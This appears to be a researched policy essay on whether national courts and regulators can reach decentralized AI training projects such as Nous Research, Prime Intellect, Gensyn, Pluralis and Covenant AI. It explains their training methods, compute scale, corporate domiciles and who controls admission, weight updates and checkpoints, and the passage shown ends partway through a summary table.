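# Can Home-State Law Reach Decentralized AI Training Projects? Their Companies, Coordinators and Investors

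## What decentralized training is, and the claim that it has no jurisdiction

Decentralized training means training an AI model on computers that belong to many independent parties and exchange their work over the internet. Large AI companies train their models in data centers that they own or rent. Since about 2024, startups including Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Gensyn and Pluralis have tried to train models without such data centers, as have several projects on Bittensor, a blockchain network (a blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in sync without a central administrator). Individuals and firms lend these projects their graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI.

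Some backers of decentralized training conclude that if the machines are everywhere, no one government has authority over what they do. This matters because many proposals for governing AI start with computing power, or compute, since chips are easier to count and withhold than software or ideas. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), a proposal for one such system, describes a decentralized protocol as one that "attacks this bottleneck directly". But a project could be within a court's reach and still have no present legal duty and be very hard to stop. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating jurisdiction, legal duty and the practical ability to stop a project as the same thing.

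### Why a training run normally sits in one building

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it continues a piece of text. Training sets those numbers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips process a batch of text, make a small change to the weights so that they fit the batch better, pass the change to the other chips, and repeat this a vast number of times. The list of proposed changes is called the gradient. In the most common arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients so that all the copies stay identical.

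That averaging keeps the chips close together, because they must exchange the gradient after every batch and it has as many entries as the model has weights. Conventional training requires delays of a few millionths of a second and capacity of hundreds of gigabits per second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Pluralis. A slow or broken chip also holds up all the others. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. To recover from interruptions, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can resume.

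The same procedure would be far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange of gradients would take about eight days. Training required about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years at that speed.

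### Synchronizing rarely and sending little

One way to reduce the traffic between machines is to synchronize them less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for many "inner steps" before the machines merge their results in one "outer step". With up to 500 inner steps, traffic fell 500-fold and the model came out only slightly worse. The loss in quality grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI estimates, in what it calls a naive extrapolation, that 10,000 machines would need six times the computation of a centralized run.

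The machines can also send less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for a model with 72 billion weights that the company Covenant AI trained on Bittensor. Every participant begins a round with the same weights, θ, and trains alone for 30 steps on its own share of the text. It then subtracts its new weights from θ to get a "pseudo-gradient", which records the net effect of all 30 steps. The participant keeps the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in the pseudo-gradient, rounds each to 2 bits, and adds a 12-bit label for its position. Each kept value therefore takes 14 bits and replaces 64 values that would ordinarily take 32 bits each, a 146-fold compression. The participant stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small changes that continue in the same direction are eventually sent. Everyone downloads the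 selected pseudo-gradients, averages them to get Δ, and computes the new shared weights as θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the step.

The participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds synchronizing, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. Pluralis instead split the model itself, so that each machine holds only a few layers and an ordinary gaming GPU can take part. Its 2026 run reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralized baseline.

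A contributor is a person or firm that lends computing power to a run. The protocol is the published set of rules and software by which contributors' machines cooperate. A run still needs a coordinating node, or orchestrator, to admit contributors, assign work, or decide which updates and checkpoints count. This node can be a server, an on-chain program (one that runs on a blockchain) or a key holder. In the Covenant run, a "validator" tested whether each pseudo-gradient improved the model on sample text and chose which ones to include in the average.

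"Token" has two unrelated meanings in this field. In AI, a token is a fragment of text, so the 1.1 trillion tokens of the Covenant run measure how much text the model was trained on. In cryptocurrency, a token is a tradable unit on a blockchain that many of these projects use to pay contributors or raise money.

### Distributed or decentralized

Policy writers often use one word for several kinds of training that extend beyond a single data center. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two kinds in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In their terms, distributed training uses several distant pools of compute coordinated by a central entity, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Decentralized training uses compute that a community provides "without a central coordinating entity", and their example is Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 model.

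Transformer quotes two compute governance researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think fears about governments losing track of training are overstated, because only about a dozen companies own data centers that could deliver frontier-scale compute, even across several sites. Their argument is about large firms with many data centers, so it does not extend to a network of volunteers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from autumn 2024, also uses "decentralized" for training across data centers, and treats the volunteer version as an extreme and unlikely case.

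Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training by the absence of a central coordinator, but a page later they write that no training protocol has achieved full decentralization, though some projects have made it a goal. Read strictly, their definition covered no existing project when they published, not even INTELLECT-1. They also help explain why, since a run can be centralized in its algorithm, if the copies of the model synchronize through one server, or in its operation, if an organization assigns the work and monitors the machines.

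The same tension between claims of decentralization and central control appears in newer work. Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity "owns or orchestrates the cluster" in their system, but a component called the Authorizer admits every machine to the run, and Pluralis hosts the services that save checkpoints. When Covenant AI quit Bittensor in April 2026, it accused one of the network's founders of "decentralization theatre", according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog.

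Training is decentralized if one model is trained on computers that belong to many independent parties. This definition fits the existing projects and leaves open whether anyone coordinates a given run, which is a question of fact. It suits a legal inquiry better than a definition that rules out a coordinator, because that would exclude in advance the person a court would look for.

### How large the runs are

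Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of text tokens. The table applies this estimate to four decentralized runs and compares each with xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Run | Weights | Text tokens | Approximate FLOP | Grok 4 used |
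|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times more |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 1,700 times more |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 1,000 times more |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | 19,000 times more |

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Neither of the two 2026 runs in the table, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, exceeds that range. 0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's claim to the record, saying that it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. The number of weights alone does not show which run used more compute, because compute depends as much on the amount of training text.

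Meanwhile, compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which in November 2026 put the largest known data center at the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so the newest models have probably used more compute than it did. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark estimated that the Covenant run had perhaps 160 chips working at a time and called it "a long way from the frontier". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with such projects to some extent, but people who want alternatives to the big laboratories have reached much the same conclusion. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (Vance-Law and Bligen, 2026), which mapped nearly thirty working systems for the Decentralization Research Center, found that frontier-scale training remains concentrated.

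The best argument on the other side is that decentralized runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If they and frontier runs both kept growing at their current rates, decentralized runs would catch up in roughly five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's could supply about 3 × 10²⁷, enough for a frontier run in 2025, but nobody has assembled such a network for AI. Epoch AI thinks training at that scale over the internet is technically feasible but expects decentralized projects to fall short of the necessary compute this decade.

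### The claim in three strengths

The weakest version of the jurisdiction claim rests on the fact that contributors are in many countries. When Prime Intellect was training INTELLECT-2 in 2025, Import AI, Clark's newsletter, counted 18 contributors across America, Australia and Northern Europe. Having contributors in many countries has little legal effect. A shipping company with agents in forty ports is still subject to the courts of the country where it is incorporated.

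A stronger version of the claim is that no single state can stop a training run. Jake Brukhman, the founder of the cryptocurrency investment firm CoinFund, argued this in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, published in Fair Observer in July 2026. He wrote that a data center "can be outspent, sanctioned, or seized", but that a network of millions of laptops, phones and servers around the world cannot. Brukhman has a financial interest in decentralized training. CoinDesk's conference profile, *Jake Brukhman*, lists Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Gensyn among the investments he has led. *Our Investment in Pluralis*, by Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma, announced that CoinFund had backed Pluralis in 2024 and was co-leading its next funding round.

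His essay also claims more than the evidence supports. It cites Epoch AI's finding on growth but omits Epoch AI's conclusion that the projects are unlikely to catch up this decade. No run in the table came close to millions of machines. Pluralis counted 330 contributor nodes, and the Covenant run recorded at least 70 participants, each expected to supply eight or more Nvidia B200s. B200s are data-center chips, housed in buildings that have addresses and electricity bills. A state can seize them like any other chips, though it would have to find enough of them to affect the run.

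The strongest version of the claim is that no state can reach the founders, operators or investors. Brukhman's sentence about seizure does not go that far, because it is about hardware. Kryś and colleagues come closest, but they raise it only as a possibility. They think that if someone built a true peer-to-peer network, in which the machines coordinate directly without a central server, training might proceed "with no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

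*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a related argument from Mueller, a critic of compute governance, that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. The paper itself acknowledges that frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Both points are about finding machines, which is a separate matter from reaching companies and their officers. Epoch AI concludes only that decentralized projects limit what regulation can affect "at least insofar as" enforcement relies on large data centers.

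### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers divide a state's authority into three powers, and the claim sounds different for each.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for someone, and it can extend well beyond a state's borders. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets duties for companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established.

Jurisdiction to adjudicate is a court's power to try someone, and it requires a connection between the defendant and the place where the court sits. A corporation formed in Delaware can be sued there over its conduct anywhere in the world, but a volunteer in Norway who has never dealt with Delaware could usually have the case dismissed.

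Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel, by seizing property, freezing accounts or making an arrest. It is the most territorial of the three, because one state's officers may not act on another's soil without consent. Within a state's own territory, it can work quickly. In June 2026, a US export-control order led to a model shutdown at Anthropic. Olivia Stephanie reported in *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk* that Brukhman presented the episode as a reason to build decentralized networks.

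Scattering contributors over many countries mainly makes it harder to enforce the law against each individual contributor. A project's home state is the country or US state where its legal entity is incorporated or run, or where its leaders live. That state will often hold all three powers over the entity and its leaders, and can use them without reaching the volunteer in Norway.

### What the strong claim has to assume

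For the strongest version to be true of a project, five things must hold.

1. There is no entity to summon: no company or foundation that owns the code, employs the engineers or signs the contracts.
2. No one is in control. Nobody can admit or expel contributors, change the rules, or decide which checkpoint counts as the model.
3. There is no funder to press, whether an investor with a stake or an issuer whose token pays for the work.
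4. Nothing is lost by moving abroad, so that a project with an entity or a founder at home could escape by leaving.
5. The run survives its founders, and goes on if they obey an order to stop.

The first three must all be true, because a single company in one country, if it matters to the run, is enough to defeat the claim that no state can reach anyone who matters. The fourth is a fallback for projects that do have such a company. The fifth is separate from whether a state can reach the founders, and it is most of what Brukhman's argument needs. A state might win every case against a project's founders while the training continues. Alternatively, the founders might have left the country while the run still depends on a server they left behind.

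## Where the projects are incorporated and run

A project is beyond the reach of every court only if it has no company or foundation that a court could summon. Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Gensyn each work through at least one corporation, and all three have clear ties to the United States. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about which US state the company is incorporated in and, for Gensyn, which of three related entities is responsible for what.

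### Four meanings of location

A company can be in several places at once. Its domicile is the place whose law created it. Founders can form a Delaware corporation by filing a short certificate, without renting an office or hiring anyone in the state. A company's headquarters is where its senior managers run it. Its founders and staff may live elsewhere, especially if they work remotely. Its contracts usually name the law that governs disputes, and the parties can choose the law of a place where neither has an office.

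Courts in the state where a US corporation is incorporated or has its headquarters can generally hear lawsuits over any of its activities. Where the founders live also matters, because courts can issue orders to individuals and police can arrest them. The law chosen in a contract matters least here. It binds only the people who accepted the contract, so it does not restrict regulators or prosecutors.

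Even projects run by people who dislike governments have practical reasons to form an entity. An entity can sell shares to investors and hire employees. In the United States, a court may also treat people who run a business together without one as a general partnership, which makes each of them personally liable for its debts. But incorporated companies must have somewhere to receive legal papers. Delaware requires every corporation to keep a registered agent in the state, a person or firm that accepts those papers on its behalf. The United Kingdom requires a registered office where documents will reach someone acting for the company. Incorporating in either place therefore gives courts a way to summon the project.

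### Nous Research

Nous Research trained its Consilience model on Psyche, its network for pooling contributors' machines. The company's *Terms of Service*, last updated on 10 November 2026, identifies it as Nous Research, Inc., a Delaware corporation. Customers agree to settle disputes before a single arbitrator in Cupertino, California, under the rules of JAMS, a private arbitration firm. California law governs the contract, and both sides accept the exclusive jurisdiction of the federal courts in San Francisco. The company does not permit use of its services in any jurisdiction that would not enforce all of these terms.

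The terms do not limit what a government can do, and they expressly leave both sides free to pursue enforcement through federal, state or local agencies. They also excuse Nous Research for outages caused by an "act of government" and let it suspend an account without notice if the law requires it. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows it to disclose personal information in response to a subpoena or a government request. Clauses like these are standard in American software contracts, so they are weak evidence of the company's attitude to regulation, but they do show that it deals with its customers as an ordinary US firm.

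In its terms, Nous Research also warns that its services may fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on sending technology abroad, and under sanctions administered by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. The terms bar customers from making the services accessible from any country, or to any person, that these rules exclude. The sanctions bind a Delaware corporation regardless of its contracts.

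These terms probably do not cover Psyche. Nous Research defines its "Platform" as a list of products: its portal, an interface for developers to use its models, an application called Forge, a chat site and a merchandise store. Psyche is not on the list. The terms also apply to the company's "Services", a word missing from the list of definitions, so a lawyer could argue that Psyche is one of them. The definition of the company's website includes every subdomain of nousresearch.com, which could cover a Psyche page hosted there. But the permissions that customers receive are for storing data, sending prompts to models and directing software agents. The terms do not mention lending a GPU to a training run or receiving payment for it.

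A contributor who only runs the Psyche software has therefore probably not agreed to arbitrate in Cupertino. The privacy policy does not mention Psyche either, but it is broader and could cover data about contributors, because it extends to "research" interactions and to other dealings with the company, online or offline. None of this affects whether a court can summon Nous Research, Inc., which is a Delaware corporation in all its work, including Psyche.

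Nous Research's headquarters are less certain. The startup directory entry *Nous Research* on starthere.co places the company in New York and describes the work as remote, while *Nous Research* on Startups.fm places it in San Francisco. Such directories are weak evidence, and the company's privacy policy gives only an email address. A company whose staff work remotely may not have a headquarters in the ordinary sense. A headquarters in either city would give a second US state authority over the company.

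### Prime Intellect

The company behind the INTELLECT models is Prime Intellect, Inc. That name appears in both edgar.tools' *Prime Intellect raises $82.5M in private equity offering* (2026), an automated summary of a Form D dated 1 July 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026). Form D is the notice a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when it sells shares privately.

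Like anyone who files a Form D, the company had to appoint the SEC's secretary as an agent to receive legal papers in lawsuits over its share offering, including any brought by the US government. The appointment would not help a regulator whose complaint was about AI training.

Prime Intellect is probably a Delaware corporation, but the evidence is indirect. ZoomInfo's *Prime Intellect*, a data broker's profile, lists the company's headquarters as a numbered suite in Dover, Delaware. It also describes the company as based in San Francisco, so the Dover suite is more likely to be a mailing address or a registered agent's office. Form D requires a company to state where it was incorporated, but the summary on edgar.tools omits this. A search found no terms of service or privacy policy that would settle the question.

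The evidence for San Francisco is much better. Hemmadi (2026), in *Radical Ventures leads US$130M financing for AI model maker Prime Intellect*, calls the company San Francisco-based, as do other business publications. On Built In's recruitment page, *Prime Intellect*, almost all of the recent openings required employees to work in the San Francisco office, and one allowed remote work. California could therefore treat Prime Intellect as a local company even if it was incorporated in another state, and even though the contributors it organized for INTELLECT-2 were on several continents.

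### Gensyn's three entities

Gensyn started in London. According to *Company Overview for GENSYN LIMITED (12601008)*, its Companies House entry in the UK's official register, Gensyn Limited has been a private limited company since 13 May 2020 and has its registered office at 64 Nile Street. *Gensyn Limited*, a page on a site that repackages register data, lists two directors, two employees and about £33.3 million in current assets. The office is probably virtual, since 327 companies use the same address. A virtual office does not protect the company from a lawsuit, because UK law still requires that documents sent there reach someone who acts for the company.

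An anonymous reviewer in Own Your Mind's *Gensyn* put the team at 44 in April 2026. If that figure and the count of two employees are both right, most of the team must work as contractors or for another entity.

There is now at least one other candidate, Gensyn, Inc. Gensyn's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect on 30 September, names it as the company responsible for users' personal data and places it in the United States, without specifying the state. Gensyn Limited has become an "affiliate" and the group's representative in the United Kingdom and the European Union. EU data protection law generally requires such a representative to be established in an EU member state, and the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020. The policy therefore does not identify anyone inside the EU on whom a regulator there could serve a notice.

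The word "affiliate" does not show whether the US company owns the British one, and neither does the register data. *Gensyn Limited* lists no owners. UK companies must generally publish the names of individuals who hold more than a quarter of the shares, so the list could be empty because many people hold small stakes or because the company belongs to a private US parent with no majority owner.

The third entity is the Gensyn Foundation. Gensyn (2025) announced its token sale on 15 December 2025 in a press release issued from George Town, Grand Cayman, which named the foundation as the seller. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* also reports that the foundation raised the money. A US trademark application supports the Cayman address. According to *GENSYN Trademark*, a directory page drawn from US trademark records, the Gensyn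 Foundation of 190 Elgin Avenue, George Town, applied on 20 March 2026 to register the name GENSYN. The application covers software for taking part in a decentralized peer-to-peer network.

The three entities appear to have different roles. Gensyn, Inc. takes responsibility for the website and for Delphi, a platform on which people trade on the outcomes of future events. Gensyn Limited holds substantial assets and represents the group in Europe. The foundation sold the token and is seeking the trademark. Own Your Mind's anonymous reviewer says that the foundation controls the community treasury, which received 40.4% of all tokens, while the two directors of Gensyn Limited made every decision about the protocol. That opinion predates the appearance of Gensyn, Inc. in the privacy policy, so it may no longer describe who makes decisions.

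Gensyn does not distinguish between the three in public. The December announcement defines "Gensyn" as the foundation but quotes Ben Fielding as co-founder and chief executive of "Gensyn AI". The foundation also capped the token's valuation at $1 billion to match the price of the last funding round, in which investors had backed the business as a whole. Four months later, Gensyn announced Delphi from London. Kraken's *Crypto Asset Risk Disclosure* (2026), which the cryptocurrency exchange wrote for British customers, names Fielding and his co-founder Harry Grieve as the people behind Gensyn but does not identify the legal entity that issued the token.

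Gensyn began as a British company and, six years later, made a US corporation responsible for its main products, which does not look like an attempt to escape powerful governments. But a company that a court can summon may still be unable to do what the court orders. Gensyn records Delphi's markets and trades on a public blockchain and warns users that it cannot change or delete them. If a court ordered Gensyn, Inc. to erase a customer's trades, the company could delete its own copies but not the ones on the blockchain.

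Gensyn also has no decentralized training at present for a court to stop. It has moved RL Swarm, its system for training models jointly over the internet, to an archive of old products. Gensyn states in its developer documentation that "No official swarms are running at this time."

### What the offshore foundation changes

Software cannot sign a contract or own property, so a network that wants a treasury or a trademark needs a legal person to hold it. Lawyers writing in Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025), a guide to financial technology law, apply the same reasoning to AI systems that act on their own. They recommend giving such a system a legal entity that can act for it, and consider the Cayman Islands foundation company particularly effective.

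A Cayman foundation company can operate without shareholders, so founders can set aside tokens for a network without holding the tokens themselves. Cayman law requires the company to have directors and a locally licensed secretary, whose business address serves as its registered office. It is unclear whether the Gensyn Foundation took this form. Either way, it has a name and an address in the Cayman Islands, a British Overseas Territory with its own courts and financial regulator.

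The split could still make enforcement harder. An order against Gensyn, Inc. would not automatically bind the foundation, because the two are separate legal entities. A court can often order a parent company to use its shares to control a subsidiary, but that method fails if the foundation has no shareholders. A US agency that wanted the treasury might have to persuade a Cayman court to help, or show that the same people run both organizations.

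The split matters less to a government that wants to stop training, because the foundation's known roles concern the token and the brand, while the operating companies have the engineers and the products. Adding a foundation also gives more governments authority over some part of the project. Gensyn now has entities or addresses in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Cayman Islands, and each government can make demands of the part within its borders.

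The table lists the five entities. A place of incorporation marked "probably" is inferred from an address or the form of the company's name.

| Entity | Place of incorporation | Headquarters or office | Law chosen in its terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Research, Inc. | Delaware | New York or San Francisco; directories disagree | California | Nous Research |
| Prime Intellect, Inc. | Probably Delaware | San Francisco | No terms found | edgar.tools; ZoomInfo; Hemmadi |
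| Gensyn, Inc. | Probably a US state, not named | United States, city not named | No terms found | Gensyn |
| Gensyn Limited | United Kingdom | Registered office in London | No terms found | Companies House |
| Gensyn Foundation | Probably Cayman Islands | George Town, Grand Cayman | No terms found | *GENSYN Trademark* |

### Cases that are harder to place

0G Labs announced its 107-billion-parameter model from San Francisco and developed the training technology with China Mobile, a state-controlled Chinese telecommunications company. Where a company issues a press release is weak evidence of its domicile. Gensyn, for example, has issued announcements from both George Town and London, and now describes itself as based in the United States.

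Suppose 0G Labs is nevertheless a US company. The US government could then order it to stop training or to end its work with China Mobile, but could not give orders to China Mobile's engineers in China or seize computers there. The Chinese government could control China Mobile but not a company in San Francisco. Every participant would answer to some government, but neither government could stop the whole project alone, and the two might not want to help each other.

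How easily a government could find the hardware also depends on who owned it. If China Mobile or 0G Labs supplied all the machines, the run was distributed rather than decentralized, and a government could find them by asking that company, but finding them would be much harder if many independent parties supplied them. The size of the model does not show who supplied the machines.

Pluralis must also have a legal entity, because CoinFund could not have invested in the project without one. The investment does not show which country the entity was formed in or where its managers work. CoinFund's location does not show this either, since venture capital firms often invest in foreign companies.

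Each project on Bittensor is a subnet, with its own operator, task and token inside a larger network. Covenant AI, one such operator, is a company, so a court in its domicile could summon it. The summons would reach the people who designed and ran the training, but not necessarily whoever controls the blockchain that pays the contributors.

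## Who coordinates a training run

Courts can summon the companies behind Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Gensyn. Doing so could affect any training run that needs a server, credential or decision from the company. If a run could continue without these, a defender of the strong claim can argue that summoning the company would achieve nothing, because a company that only publishes software does not control the people who run it.

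### Seven things somebody has to do

Many parties cannot train one model together unless some person or program performs seven functions:

1. Admission: letting machines into the run and removing them.
2. Assignment: telling each machine which text or tasks to work on and, if the model is split up, which part to hold.
3. Combination: merging the contributors' updates into one set of weights.
4. Checking: catching faulty or dishonest work.
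5. Storage: saving checkpoints and supplying them to newcomers.
6. Payment: recording contributions and rewarding them.
7. Settings and stopping: choosing the data and the size of the training steps, and deciding when to restart or end the run.

Some of these functions give an operator more power than others. An operator that alone combines the updates decides what the model becomes, whereas one that only pays contributors can discourage them by paying less. Someone may still control a function that is run by a program on a blockchain, because whoever wrote the program may hold a key that can change it.

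### Who lets machines in

Operators call a run "permissionless" when contributors can join without individual approval. Lidin and colleagues use the word to distinguish Covenant-72B from Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience, which accepted only approved contributors.

INTELLECT-1 trained for 42 days in October and November 2024. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 providers lent it computing power. Some were companies, such as Arcee AI and Hugging Face, and others appear only under online handles. At most 14 of their servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, took part at once, in up to eight data centers on three continents. Prime Intellect connected all the servers in one private network using the commercial service Tailscale. Each server sent a signal every two seconds to a master key-value store, a small shared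 database, and the system dropped any server that sent no signal for six seconds.

For INTELLECT-2, in 2025, Prime Intellect opened much of the work to strangers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how a machine joined. The contributor's software checked the hardware, sent its details and internet address to a "discovery service", and registered on a blockchain ledger. The machine could not start work until a server called the orchestrator found it through the discovery service and sent it a signed invitation. No employee had to approve a contributor, but Prime Intellect hosted both the discovery service and the orchestrator, so every invitation came from its server.

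Pluralis set stricter admission rules for Pluralis-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model it trained from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Its Authorizer, which Avraham and colleagues call "a single admission and trust authority", required each machine to have at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a 200-megabit download speed and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. The Authorizer also tried to verify that each machine was running an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software, and it limited the run to about 60 contributors at a time. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, 208 of which were admitted at least once. Each admitted machine received a signed credential that soon expired, so Pluralis could remove a contributor by declining to renew it.

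The limit on delay also restricted where contributors' machines could be. Pluralis Research's *Quick Start*, a guide for contributors who rent a machine, tells them to pick one in the United States, Canada or Mexico, because machines elsewhere fail the 80-millisecond test. The same limit applied to Pluralis-8B, so most of its contributors' machines were probably in North America too. Many were probably rented, because the median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming computer has. A run open to the whole world in principle may therefore have most of its hardware within reach of three governments.

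Covenant-72B, by contrast, let anyone with the hardware register on Bittensor and submit updates, and at least 70 participants had an update accepted over the run. An update affected the model only if the validator accepted it. On average, about 24 participants submitted an update in each round, and the validator accepted about 17 of them, with a maximum of 20. The operator now exercised control by deciding which updates to use rather than who could join.

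### Who changes the weights

INTELLECT-1 had the strictest admission of the runs but spread the job of combining updates most widely. The contributors' servers combined the updates among themselves with a procedure called a ring all-reduce, in which no server has a special role. The servers form a circle and cut their updates into slices. Each server passes a slice to its neighbor, which adds its own version and passes the sum on. Once a slice has gone all the way around, it holds the total from every server. The servers then send the totals around again so that all of them finish with the same average. A background process measured the connections and reordered the circle to avoid the slowest links.

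That works when the operator already knows the contributors, since one dishonest server in a ring could corrupt the average for everybody. Operators who admit strangers need some other protection, and each of the three open runs got it by giving more power to a trusted party.

In INTELLECT-2, only a trusted cluster could change the model's weights. The project used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. Outside contributors generated the attempts on their own machines, and the cluster trained on them and sent out each new version of the weights. Generating attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so contributors supplied roughly four-fifths of the compute, but they could influence the model only through the attempts they submitted.

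Contributors to Pluralis's training run could change the model's weights, but only Pluralis's machines could average them. Pluralis split the model into seven groups of layers, or stages, and contributors could hold only the middle five, which Pluralis calls the body. Pluralis alone ran the first stage, or head, on 8 machines and the last stage, or tail, on 16. It also kept 4 machines in each body stage. It restricted averaging to its own machines for reliability, because a contributor that left partway through averaging would have spoiled the result for everyone else in its stage.

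The head and tail alone made up 30% of the pooled computing power in the middle of the run, based on measurements from Avraham and colleagues. If Pluralis's machines in the body stages were of the same type, the company's share was a little over half. Its share was higher at the start. On 19 May, the day before the largest wave of contributors joined, Pluralis Research's public dashboard attributed 92% of the computing power to the company's own machines.

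Covenant-72B fell between INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B in how centralized its coordination was. Each participant calculated the new weights itself, but only from the updates that the validator had chosen.

Nous Research gave several of these functions to a program on Solana, a public blockchain. In Psyche's published code, the program keeps the list of participants, moves them all through the phases of each round, and provides the random number that determines who trains on which data. Participants exchange updates directly, and selected participants, called witnesses, attest to which updates arrived. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the network as "secured by the consensus of the Solana blockchain". That consensus ensures that everyone sees the same record, but a run still has an operator. The account that creates a Psyche run can pause it, and whoever holds a Solana program's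 upgrade key can normally change the program unless they have given up the key. Consilience was also restricted to approved contributors.

### Who catches bad work

INTELLECT-2 had the most precise check because its contributors ran a model, which is much easier to verify than training one well. As a contributor's machine generated text, it recorded a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then ran the text through the same model and compared fingerprints, which took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the text. If a contributor had secretly used a smaller or altered model, the fingerprints would not match.

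The system also picked the problems, because contributors might otherwise have chosen easy ones. It used a number calculated from the contributor's address, the training step and how many submissions the contributor had already made, and the validator could repeat the calculation. If a submission failed, the contributor incurred a penalty and lost its place in the pool.

The Covenant validator had a harder task, because no simple test shows whether a machine trained honestly. It tested whether each update improved the model, once on text assigned to that participant and once on text assigned to others. Lidin and colleagues call this test the LossScore. An update that helped more on the others' text suggested that the participant had copied someone else's work, and the update received a negative score. The system also scaled every accepted update relative to the median size so that no single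 participant could dominate the average.

Pluralis relied mostly on access control, checking each contributor's software on entry and keeping the ability to withdraw credentials later. In May 2026, Pluralis Research's *Overview* of the system described defenses against deliberate disruption by contributors as future work. INTELLECT-1 avoided much of this problem by approving its contributors beforehand.

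### Who keeps the checkpoints

When a new server joined INTELLECT-1, it copied the model directly from another contributor while the rest of the run paused for 30 to 60 minutes. INTELLECT-2 sent new weights through relay servers that kept the last five versions. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting contributors pass the weights among themselves but decided against it, partly because contributors would have seen one another's IP addresses and could have attacked each other.

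In the Pluralis run, the company's own machines saved a checkpoint every 500 steps to S3, Amazon's storage service, and contributors downloaded it from there. Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights" in their system. That was true of the contributors, but Pluralis held every part of the model because it had machines in all seven stages and saved the checkpoints.

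### Who pays, and who decides when to stop

INTELLECT-1's contributors donated their computing power. INTELLECT-2 recorded contributions and penalties on a test version of Prime Intellect's ledger. Pluralis showed contributors a score and a ranking. Covenant's participants earned Bittensor tokens under rules that Covenant AI did not fully control.

Decisions about settings may be the clearest sign of who was in charge. About 80% of the way through INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect changed the mix of training text. When four of its twelve servers dropped out at once, the company chose to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The Covenant team held one setting, the learning rate, constant for 13,500 steps because fewer participants than expected had turned up. Later, when progress stalled, it cut the size of the shared step, α, from 1 to 0.65. The participants were independent of the team, but they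 all had to adopt its new α together, or their copies of the model would have drifted apart.

Pluralis had set its learning-rate schedule to run for 154,900 steps and ended training after about 60,000.

The table shows who performed each function. It leaves out RL Swarm, which Gensyn has archived, because RL Swarm did not train a shared model.

| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Consilience | Pluralis-8B | Covenant-72B |
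|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Pluralis | Covenant AI |
| Contributors | 30; up to 14 servers at once | 18, by Import AI's count | Not clear | 330 machines; about 60 at once | At least 70; up to 20 per round |
| Admission | Approved list | Company's orchestrator | Approved list | Company's Authorizer | Open registration on Bittensor |
| Assignment | Company's software | Company's orchestrator | Program on Solana | Company's Authorizer and routing machines | Fixed rules, enforced by validator |
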